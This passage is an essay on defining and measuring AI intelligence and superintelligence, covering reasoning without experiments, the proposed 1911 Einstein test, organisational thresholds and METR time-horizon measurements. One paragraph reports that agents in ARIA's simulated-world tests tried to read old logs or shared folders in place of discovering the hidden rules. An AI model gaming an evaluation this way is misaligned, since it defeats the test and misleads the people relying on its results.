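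Bennett represents a system and its world as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world in which the system pursues its goals. Success depends on all three, so a claim about the software alone is subjective. The main evidence for this is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's ranking depends on the reference machine.

Bennett instead treats the mind as part of the environment. A task is a set of inputs with the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a constraint on outputs. To learn, a system should choose the *weakest* policy that fits its examples, the one that leaves the most possibilities open. Suppose every ripe fruit a child has picked was also red. "Pick ripe fruit" and "pick ripe, red fruit" both fit, but the first is weaker. If a language had one short word for "ripe and red", the second rule might be shorter, but that rule would still allow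 fewer cases. Bennett therefore regards weakness as objective in a way that simplicity isn't.

The definition is not fully objective, because how many possibilities a policy leaves open depends on a vocabulary, the finite set of facts that a particular body or computer can register. Bennett responds by comparing vocabularies. The best would contain every fact, though no physical system could have such a vocabulary. Bennett also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because unequal weights would mean that the environment favors some goals. Equal weights led to a tie in the no-free-lunch theorems, and the same seems to happen here if we take the paper's definitions literally. For any set of inputs, exactly one set of correct outputs suits a given policy, so each policy is correct for about the same number of tasks. Bennett relies on earlier proofs for the claim that weak policies have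 an advantage, and those proofs may define success more generously.

Bennett concludes that AGI "will be safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, because real systems have finite vocabularies and large vocabularies make tasks intractable. These limits are real, but people also have finite bodies and vocabularies, and Bennett's argument doesn't establish how far above human ability the limits on AGI lie.

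The first half of the paper is more persuasive. "Superintelligent software" is an incomplete description unless we also know what runs the software, how fast, and with what access to the world. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed only because of the software around the model. In practice, developers can easily fix this by naming the hardware and the connections along with the program. However, Bennett's theory doesn't help anyone who wants an internal criterion, because it describes minds "in a purely behaviourist manner", by their inputs and outputs.

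### Intelligence in a situation

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* goes further than Bennett and treats intelligence as a judgement about behaviour in context. On this view, calling a system "superintelligent" without specifying a situation would be like calling an animal "well adapted" without specifying a habitat. A polar bear is well adapted to the Arctic, but it makes no sense to ask how well adapted it is in general.

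The paper adopts this view without arguing for it and doesn't keep to it throughout. In its case for the value of general intelligence, it calls intelligence a "meta-capability" that helps its owner acquire other capabilities and meet new threats. That sounds like something a person carries from one situation to the next. A property can also depend on situations and still belong to the thing itself. Glass is brittle because of what would happen if someone struck it, and it is brittle even while it sits in a cupboard. Someone who believes in superintelligent software could say the same of intelligence, but would then have to say which situations count, which is easy for glass because people have much the same kinds of blows in mind.

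### Looking inside a model

Block could only imagine what was going on inside his machine, but researchers can read every number in a neural network as it calculates. This access has not produced an accepted criterion of intelligence that does without behaviour. It is hard to see how the usual method could produce one directly, because it identifies what a part of a model does by that part's effect on the model's behaviour. To find the part that adds numbers, for instance, researchers look for activity that appears when the model does sums, then alter that activity and see whether the answers change.

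Some internal properties, such as a model's parameter count, can be measured without real-world trial and error. But people treat a high parameter count or a low loss as a sign of intelligence only because models with these properties have tended to do better.

An internal criterion could still start from behaviour and later become independent of it, as temperature became independent of thermometers once physicists had a theory of heat. Block thinks, as he explains in a footnote, that if psychologists found a cognitive structure that produces sensible replies, and this explained why intelligence and sensible replies occur together, we should identify intelligence with that structure.

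Block's own examples suggest that defining intelligence by internal processing will be difficult. The Martian example shows that intelligent systems may share no single kind of processing, and Block doubts that the unintelligent imitators share one either. Temperature was easier to define because one quantity, the average energy of moving molecules, explained both hot iron and hot air.

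## What can be worked out without trial and error

Nobody knows all the rules of the physical world the way a chess player knows the rules of chess, so a mind needs evidence to learn them. People can debate how much evidence a very intelligent mind would need without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that such a mind would need very little.

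### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, the average IQ is 140 and people as gifted as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Each gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, giving one bit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, and the 4,194,304 bits form a grid. Most of the world's scientists work on it for ten years and are left with two theories. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. Then a second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. By the fifth grid, the new pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

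Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near to using his evidence efficiently. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis. One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The argument is better than it sounds because the laws of physics are short and, in theory, one bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining probability. If a theory takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) to write down, then 8,000 perfectly chosen bits of evidence could in principle pick it out from all the theories of that length. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than seven million bits.

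titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 that nearly all of those bits are useless for the purpose. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains a great deal of data and almost no information. Successive frames also repeat each other. Once a reasoner knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty.

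Some of the evidence is even misleading. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of that attraction. Henry Cavendish measured such a pull in the 1790s, but only in a deliberate experiment with a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

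The fall also has simpler explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal thinks Occam's razor would count heavily against Newton's explanation. That is probably too strong, because a planet is a reasonable guess for where apples and webcams would be found.

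General relativity is even harder to infer from webcam video of a falling apple. Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the apple differ by less than one part in a billion, which is far too little to detect with a webcam whose pixels each cover perhaps a millimetre. The odds between the theories therefore stay the same whether the reasoner sees three frames or three thousand. A reasoner with Solomonoff's prior gives every computable theory some probability before it sees any video, including general relativity. But if general relativity takes 100 more bits to state than Newton's theory on the chosen reference machine, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and the video doesn't change that ratio.

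A defender could argue that the reasoner should study the light in the picture instead of the fall, because the laws of light led Einstein to special relativity. titotal doubts that this would help, since a webcam reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, and even the full spectrum would mean little to a mind that had never encountered temperature. titotal also reveals that the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that deduced either from the pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

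Yudkowsky's narrow claim, that the idea would occur to an ideal reasoner, may well be true. But titotal is right that the frames could give the hypothesis almost no probability, which makes it of little use for building anything. The story fits titotal's view quite well, since a civilisation of geniuses thought for ten years without choosing between two theories, then settled the question with two minutes of new data.

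### What one toss of a coin can tell

Some limits on thinking have exact values. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time, and someone wants to find out which it is with at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely from the biased coin as from the fair one, and a tail is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely. So each head multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A head adds 0.182 and a tail subtracts 0.223. If the coin really is biased, the average gain per toss is

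0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.02

The unit is the *nat*, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94. At 0.02 nats per toss, reaching 95% takes about 2.94 / 0.02 ≈ 147 tosses. If the coin is fair, the odds move the other way at nearly the same rate.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a strict version of this limit. With a 5% error rate either way, no rule for deciding when to stop can bring the average below about 130 tosses. If the number of tosses must be fixed in advance, about 270 are needed. If the biased coin lands heads only 51% of the time, each toss gives about a hundredth as much information, so the 147 tosses become roughly 15,000.

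A superintelligence that saw only heads and tails would need as many tosses as a careful student with a calculator, because the calculation is the same for both. This arithmetic also applies to testing a drug that raises the recovery rate from a known 50% to 60%, except that each toss is a patient who may take months to recover.

An intelligent system can find better evidence than tosses. It could examine how the coin was made, film the tosses and calculate how they will land, or look up somebody else's records. The bound applies to one kind of experiment, which a clever experimenter can often replace with a more informative one, but the replacement is still an observation.

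### Exploration and calendar time

Even AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computation, has to try things out. *From AGI to ASI* explains why this needs no built-in curiosity. At first AIXI is very uncertain about what sort of world it is in, and actions that would reduce this uncertainty already have a high expected reward because they let it get more reward later. Once AIXI is sure enough, it stops exploring. In the game where a player sees the two coins only after a right guess, AIXI would sometimes guess "two" just to find out if it had a sensible prior and enough rounds left, but with a dogmatic prior it might never do so.

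Google DeepMind's report also lists limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Several come from logic and computing, but three concern contact with the world. First, experiments on things that nobody can simulate precisely enough, such as weather, organisms, economies and societies, have to run in real time. Second, moving matter takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible. Third, an agent's knowledge is incomplete and its instruments have finite precision, which limits how well it can predict and control anything. The report concedes that we can rarely tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

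In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly names and criticizes the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He objects to a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by post and has working nanotechnology in days. He says this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", and simulating a cell faster doesn't help much if somebody still has to check the simulation against real cells.

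Kelly is surely right about calendar time, but he underestimates how much can still be learned from existing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, and it made many new predictions without an experiment for each. In early 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, that several physicists had failed to solve. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), one model proposed the answer and another proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the result by hand. None of this involved a collider, which Kelly says even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would need to learn anything new.

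### Proofs and proteins

The gluon result is a consequence of a theory that physicists already accept, and thinking is best suited to working out consequences. Mathematics consists entirely of them. A proof holds whatever the universe is like, and anyone can check it without an experiment. This is one reason AI has progressed so quickly in mathematics. In 2026 it helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, and a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Google DeepMind's systems solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), those systems paired language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

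AI systems use a lot of trial and error in mathematics. According to Live Science, OpenAI's fluid-flow proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. But the failed attempts happen inside the computer, where a checker can reject thousands an hour because the rules of proof are as fully known as the rules of chess.

Some of physics can be worked out without trial and error. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. The physicists who wrote the test marked several answers wrong before discovering that the mistakes were in their own solutions. All the problems required applying known methods, and the answers could be checked.

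Choosing between consistent theories, however, takes experimental evidence. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a mathematically perfect theory can describe a universe that isn't ours. Physicists already have elaborate candidates for a quantum theory of gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose among them. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran added another, an 83-page proposal developed with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra. Its formulas may prove consistent, but that alone won't show that nature follows them.

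Reasoning alone achieves less in biology. Suppose a model designs new proteins to bind to chosen targets, and 11% of the designs do. That would be an impressive rate, since a random protein would almost never bind. If each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. But nobody would know which designs worked without testing them.

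*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this point. It describes a frontier of plausible guesses between what a model's data have settled and what is plainly false. If each guess on the frontier has probability p of being true given the data, a model that makes such guesses will produce true and false ones in the ratio p to 1 − p. That means one falsehood for every discovery when p is 50%, and about eight when p is 11%. The result holds for any learning method, because p depends on what the data support, not on how well the learner reasons. Further reasoning can settle a frontier guess in mathematics, where the axioms already determine the answer, but settling one in biology requires new data.

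AI can also speed up the collection of new data. At Yale, Anthropic's Claude fires laser pulses of different shapes at a rubidium atom and collects the results, and can do a week of human work in one night, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* The experiment is well suited to AI because a machine controls every input and output and atoms respond quickly. A study of aging in mice is harder to speed up, because the mice take about as long to grow old whoever runs it.

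### Whose trials?

The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a series of conjectures and refutations, in which scientists guess at a law, work out what it implies, and give it up if observation contradicts it. No number of successes proves the law. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell extended a similar idea to all growth of knowledge, from an animal groping for food to creative thought. Campbell thought that every real gain in knowledge needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to keep the ones that succeed. By "blind" he meant that whatever produces the variations can't tell beforehand which will succeed, except by using what earlier rounds have taught. The variations don't have to be random.

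Good guesses are far from blind. An expert chemist doesn't try substances in alphabetical order, and a model whose proteins bound 11% of the time would clearly be guessing better than chance. Campbell argued that such shortcuts are themselves the results of earlier trials. Eyesight spares an animal from bumping into rocks, but evolution produced eyes through a long process of variation and selection. Thinking lets us try out actions in our heads and discard the bad ones, but only as well as our mental picture of the world allows, and on Campbell's account that picture also came from earlier trials.

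This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can nearly always trace an insight back to some earlier trial. The theory is still useful because it separates doing without one's own trials from doing without anyone's. A language model can correctly list poisonous mushrooms without having eaten any, because other people did. Its training text contains the results of centuries of farming, surgery, shipbuilding and laboratory work, including many of the failures. So when a model answers a question about the physical world without experiments, it is usually relying on other people's trials. AlphaFold relied on trials done in laboratories, and people rely partly on trials from evolution. Even Yudkowsky's star-gazers eventually read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had".

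Agents sometimes take this shortcut even when their testers don't want them to. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built simulated worlds with hidden rules that AI agents had to discover by experiment. In early runs, when agents could see old logs or shared folders, they sometimes tried to read earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. Consulting earlier results is sensible in science, but it gets in the way of testing whether an agent can discover the rules by experiment.

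### The 1911 test

To measure what a machine could work out for itself, one could give it only what people had learned from trials by a certain date. Demis Hassabis proposed this in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. As HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) describes it, researchers would train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. For Hassabis, AGI will arrive with "true creativity", which includes finding the right questions as well as answering them, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) describes another version, in which the cut-off is 1901 and the machine has to produce Einstein's papers of 1905. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh,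 Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking more broadly whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs.

Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar for superintelligence, not AGI, since hardly any human could pass it. *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that reports his objection, adds that OpenAI's fluid-flow proof doesn't pass the test, because it is a result in mathematics, not a new theory of nature.

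The test gives a machine far more to work with than three frames of an apple. From what was known by 1911, it would have Newton's and Maxwell's laws, special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, and centuries of telescope records. It would also have Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, and the puzzle of Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated this figure from his new theory without adjusting anything. This is one of the best cases of a discovery made mainly by thinking, though Einstein was matching a figure that generations of astronomers had worked out.

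*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models couldn't have come up with general relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into deduction, which draws consequences from rules; induction, which finds patterns in data; and abduction, which invents an explanation. On this account, deduction couldn't have supplied the theory's starting assumptions, and there was too little data for induction. In The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had only the tiny error in Mercury's predicted orbit to work with, and would have proposed a hidden planet, as astronomers did with Vulcan. Zahavy thinks Einstein's leap came from imagining the physical sensation of falling, and that an AI would need a realistic model of the physical world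 to do something similar.

Zahavy is right that data alone didn't force general relativity on anyone, but Einstein also had a contradiction between theories to resolve. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out. A system that searched for contradictions between accepted theories could find this one without new measurements, and today's models are good at finding contradictions. So the claim that they are structurally incapable of the leap seems too strong, though nobody has shown that they can make it.

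Even a good guess needs to be tested. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. In 1859 he used equally good reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, but it did not exist. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity but predicted that the Sun would not bend starlight. Observers at the 1919 eclipse saw the light bend by about the amount Einstein had calculated. If a machine passed Hassabis's test, its examiners would rely on such past observations to know that it had the right theory.

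### Models that have never heard of relativity

Running the test on an ordinary model would be pointless because it has read about Einstein, and hiding the names isn't enough to fix this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a check in which an open-weight model had to say which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence, using three historical episodes and two invented ones. With the names left in, the model was right 87% of the time. With the names replaced, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing, but it still scored 100% on relativity because it could recognise the theory from its algebra.

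Several groups have therefore trained models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Willison notes that its developers raise Hassabis's question about 1911, but their model can't be used to answer it, because general relativity was already famous by 1930. *GPT-1905* has a more suitable cut-off, since its training text covers Max Planck's early work but not special relativity. It has about 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers.

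Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult, since a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan can reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If nothing has leaked, a model's surprise should be higher for events after its cut-off than for earlier ones. The paper found roughly this pattern in several models, with surprise beginning to rise around the cut-off date.

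The results so far are modest. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that Machina Mirabilis, a project that limits AI to knowledge from around 1900, failed to discover relativity and quantum physics. A related effort used reinforcement learning to train a pre-1900 model to explain why the physics it knew could not account for certain observations, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. One version scored 0.58 on its physics test, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later one did better. This task is easier than Einstein's in an important way, because the people who wrote the questions already knew which observations mattered.

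These failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Open collections of modern text reach three trillion tokens, about 75 times as much as GPT-1905 had. Its developers could not have matched that because people had written far less by 1905. *From AGI to ASI* imagines a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only science from before Newton. The paper considers it "highly improbable" that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts like calculus and universal gravitation. It suggests an "abstraction barrier", meaning that a system trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. This is a thought experiment, though, and people did eventually form the concepts they needed, with the help of about two more centuries of measurements.

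## What it means to be superhuman in general

People who call a machine superhuman in general may mean that it beats people at every task, that it beats them on a weighted average of tasks, or that it outdoes large organisations. Each of these goes beyond matching one physicist at one kind of work, as a machine would do if it worked out general relativity from what people knew in 1911.

### Two systems in three domains

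Suppose that a test covers mathematics, programming and negotiation, and that people score 50 in each.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Plain average | Average if negotiation counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System X | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| System Y | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 | 70 |

X leads on the plain average, where negotiation counts for a third of the total, but Y leads once negotiation counts for more than 37.5%. Only Y beats people in every domain, but X stays above the human average until negotiation counts for two thirds, even though all the people in the table negotiate better than X.

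We can judge whether a system beats people at everything without choosing weights. The result also doesn't depend on how the examiner awards marks, as long as better work gets a higher mark. Rankings based on averages are more sensitive to such choices. If we multiply the three scores, as a geometric mean does, Y ranks higher, with 288,000 to 243,000.

If "superhuman" means better than humans at every task, a system could surpass every doctor and engineer and still fall short because it wrote poor limericks. No system could meet this standard, because a competent tic-tac-toe player can always force a draw. Most definitions therefore require superiority only at "virtually all tasks", so the result depends on how tasks are counted. Negotiation could be one task, or five hundred if the list separates kinds such as house sales and peace treaties.

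Organisations are harder to beat than individuals, because they can give each job to a different specialist. If the best specialist in each domain scores 85, a firm of three specialists would beat Y at everything, even though Y would still be superhuman in the strict sense.

### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, measures superintelligence against organisations. It requires a superintelligence to beat the best that a large group recruited from the whole human population could do, whether that comes from one brilliant person or a team of the ideal size. More concretely, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It must also take at most about a tenth of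 the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the system would have about a year to do better.

The researchers fix the date because human ability depends on tools and education, which keep improving. Without a date, a system could pass the threshold one year and fail it a few years later without having changed. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no machine could ever be superhuman. The researchers think experts could not do that in ten years with 2010 technology.

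They also considered a definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They note that this could be a much higher bar, because people might still contribute something long after machines had overtaken any unaided organisation. In chess, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone. The researchers rejected this definition partly because it encourages the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no useful thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce results that people find worthwhile.

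Fixing the date keeps the target from moving, but nobody can run the comparison, because there is no group of 20,000 experts whose knowledge stops at 2010. A judge could make a reasonable guess at how such a group would do on a famous problem that many people have failed to solve. It would be much harder to guess how well the group could run a hospital. The system would also have newer tools than the experts, and these might explain part of any win.

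Under this threshold, a superintelligence can be millions of copies of one program working together. A million copies of an ordinary office worker might outdo a corporation at checking old contracts, because the work is easy to divide, but fail at a problem that no ordinary office worker understands. This is probably why the researchers require success across virtually all tasks as well as scale. They place a system that only matches experts across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

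### Is there one scale?

Comparisons would be much simpler if all these abilities reflected a single quantity. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even unrelated ones. He proposed that a general factor, now called *g*, contributes to every mental test.

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, replied that the same pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind has ten independent abilities, and each test draws equally on five of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share two and a half abilities on average, so the average correlation between tests will be 0.5. The realists and pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or only a useful statistical summary.

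On either view, *g* describes how people differ, so even an important ability would not show up in it if everyone had that ability to the same degree.

AI models show a common factor too, since a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others. This is good evidence that a single number can summarise today's models, but weaker evidence for a single underlying ability, because developers tend to improve many skills at once by using larger models and more data of every kind.

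There are also clear exceptions. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared scores on Chollet's grid puzzles with results from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models that scored higher on one often didn't score higher on the other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, within the same job, the company's agents succeed at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

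### How an index joins tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan and Ivanov used in the dispute over perplexity, puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, introduced the method. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

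where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. A model one unit below scores 27%.

Suppose model P takes only an easy test, model R takes only a hard one, and model Q takes both. P scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, and we can set both to 0. Q scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2. Q scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above Q's capability. R scores 73% on the hard test, which puts its capability at 4. The method places P and R four units apart even though they never took the same test.

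The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. It takes few resources because it uses existing results, and Ho and colleagues found its ranking plausible. They admit that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks and that a single number oversimplifies. In the example, if the hard test consisted of pictures and Q happened to be bad at them, the method would overrate the test's difficulty and therefore R's capability.

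Pluralists object to the idea of a common scale. Oldenburg and colleagues mention Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers where it has hidden thousands of seeds, and ask how anyone could rank its abilities against the social skills of elephants. A realist can reply that different animals solve the same abstract problems, such as finding the shortest way home, by different methods. Pluralists answer that people invented the abstract problem and then attributed it to the animals.

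This objection is strongest for animals with no tasks in common. Language models all work on the same kinds of request, often from the same users, so comparing them is reasonable. A pluralist could still argue that people chose the requests, and that the ranking holds only for those requests.

Dhar and colleagues would keep the comparison but drop the word "intelligence". They want to measure *generality*, which depends on how success varies with task difficulty. Averages don't capture this variation, because a system that solves only the easy half of a set of tasks has the same average as one that solves only the hard half, though nobody would treat the two as equivalent.

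Their replacement doesn't work as a measure of superhuman ability. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a system's successes across difficulty levels. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 20 and nothing harder. Their formula gives the more capable system about 2.8 times the spread, and therefore a lower generality score.

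### Better, but by how much?

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how much more intelligent one system is than another, just as the order in which runners finish a race doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

The Epoch index has units, but they don't solve this problem because they come from the method. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on a later one. Zero has no special meaning on either, so a model at 150 isn't twice as capable as one at 75. The sizes of the gaps between scores depend on the method's S-shaped curve, on which a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% is equal to one from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the data about as well and give different gaps.

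An index measures speed accurately only if each unit represents the same amount of improvement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied AI research at Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty, but not the possibility that a unit near the top of the scale represents a smaller or larger improvement than a unit lower down.

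METR's own best-known measure uses hours, which have a real zero. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The system's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the people's.

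The ratio between two task lengths does not measure the ratio between the abilities they require. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

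Taking the hours literally also leads to odd conclusions. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to hours, that upgrade would have added more ability than all previous work on AI.

A time horizon in hours also depends on whose time it measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from index scores with the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

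Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and somebody who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier than a test. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours, so their horizon is a couple of hours at a required success rate of 50%, but only minutes at 80%.

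### Where measurement runs out

A model that gets almost everything right on a test is hard to place on a scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. That could mean less than one working day or more than a week and a half of full-time work. Cotra, who works at METR, blames a shortage of very long tasks and METR's frequent reliance on guesses of how long people would take on the ones it had. In the expanded set that METR (2026) released in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

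As models solve more of the tasks, analysts' small decisions also start to matter. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Errors that multiply every model's horizon by a similar amount would produce this pattern. ErnestScribbler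 couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

A claim that a system reliably outperforms people depends on high reliability, which is even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length. If just 2% of those tasks were broken, every model would score below 99% and have a measured horizon of zero. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together. A three-year horizon would therefore not show that an AI could replace a team for three years.

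METR published its latest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential progress continued on work that a computer can check, but models did worse when the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

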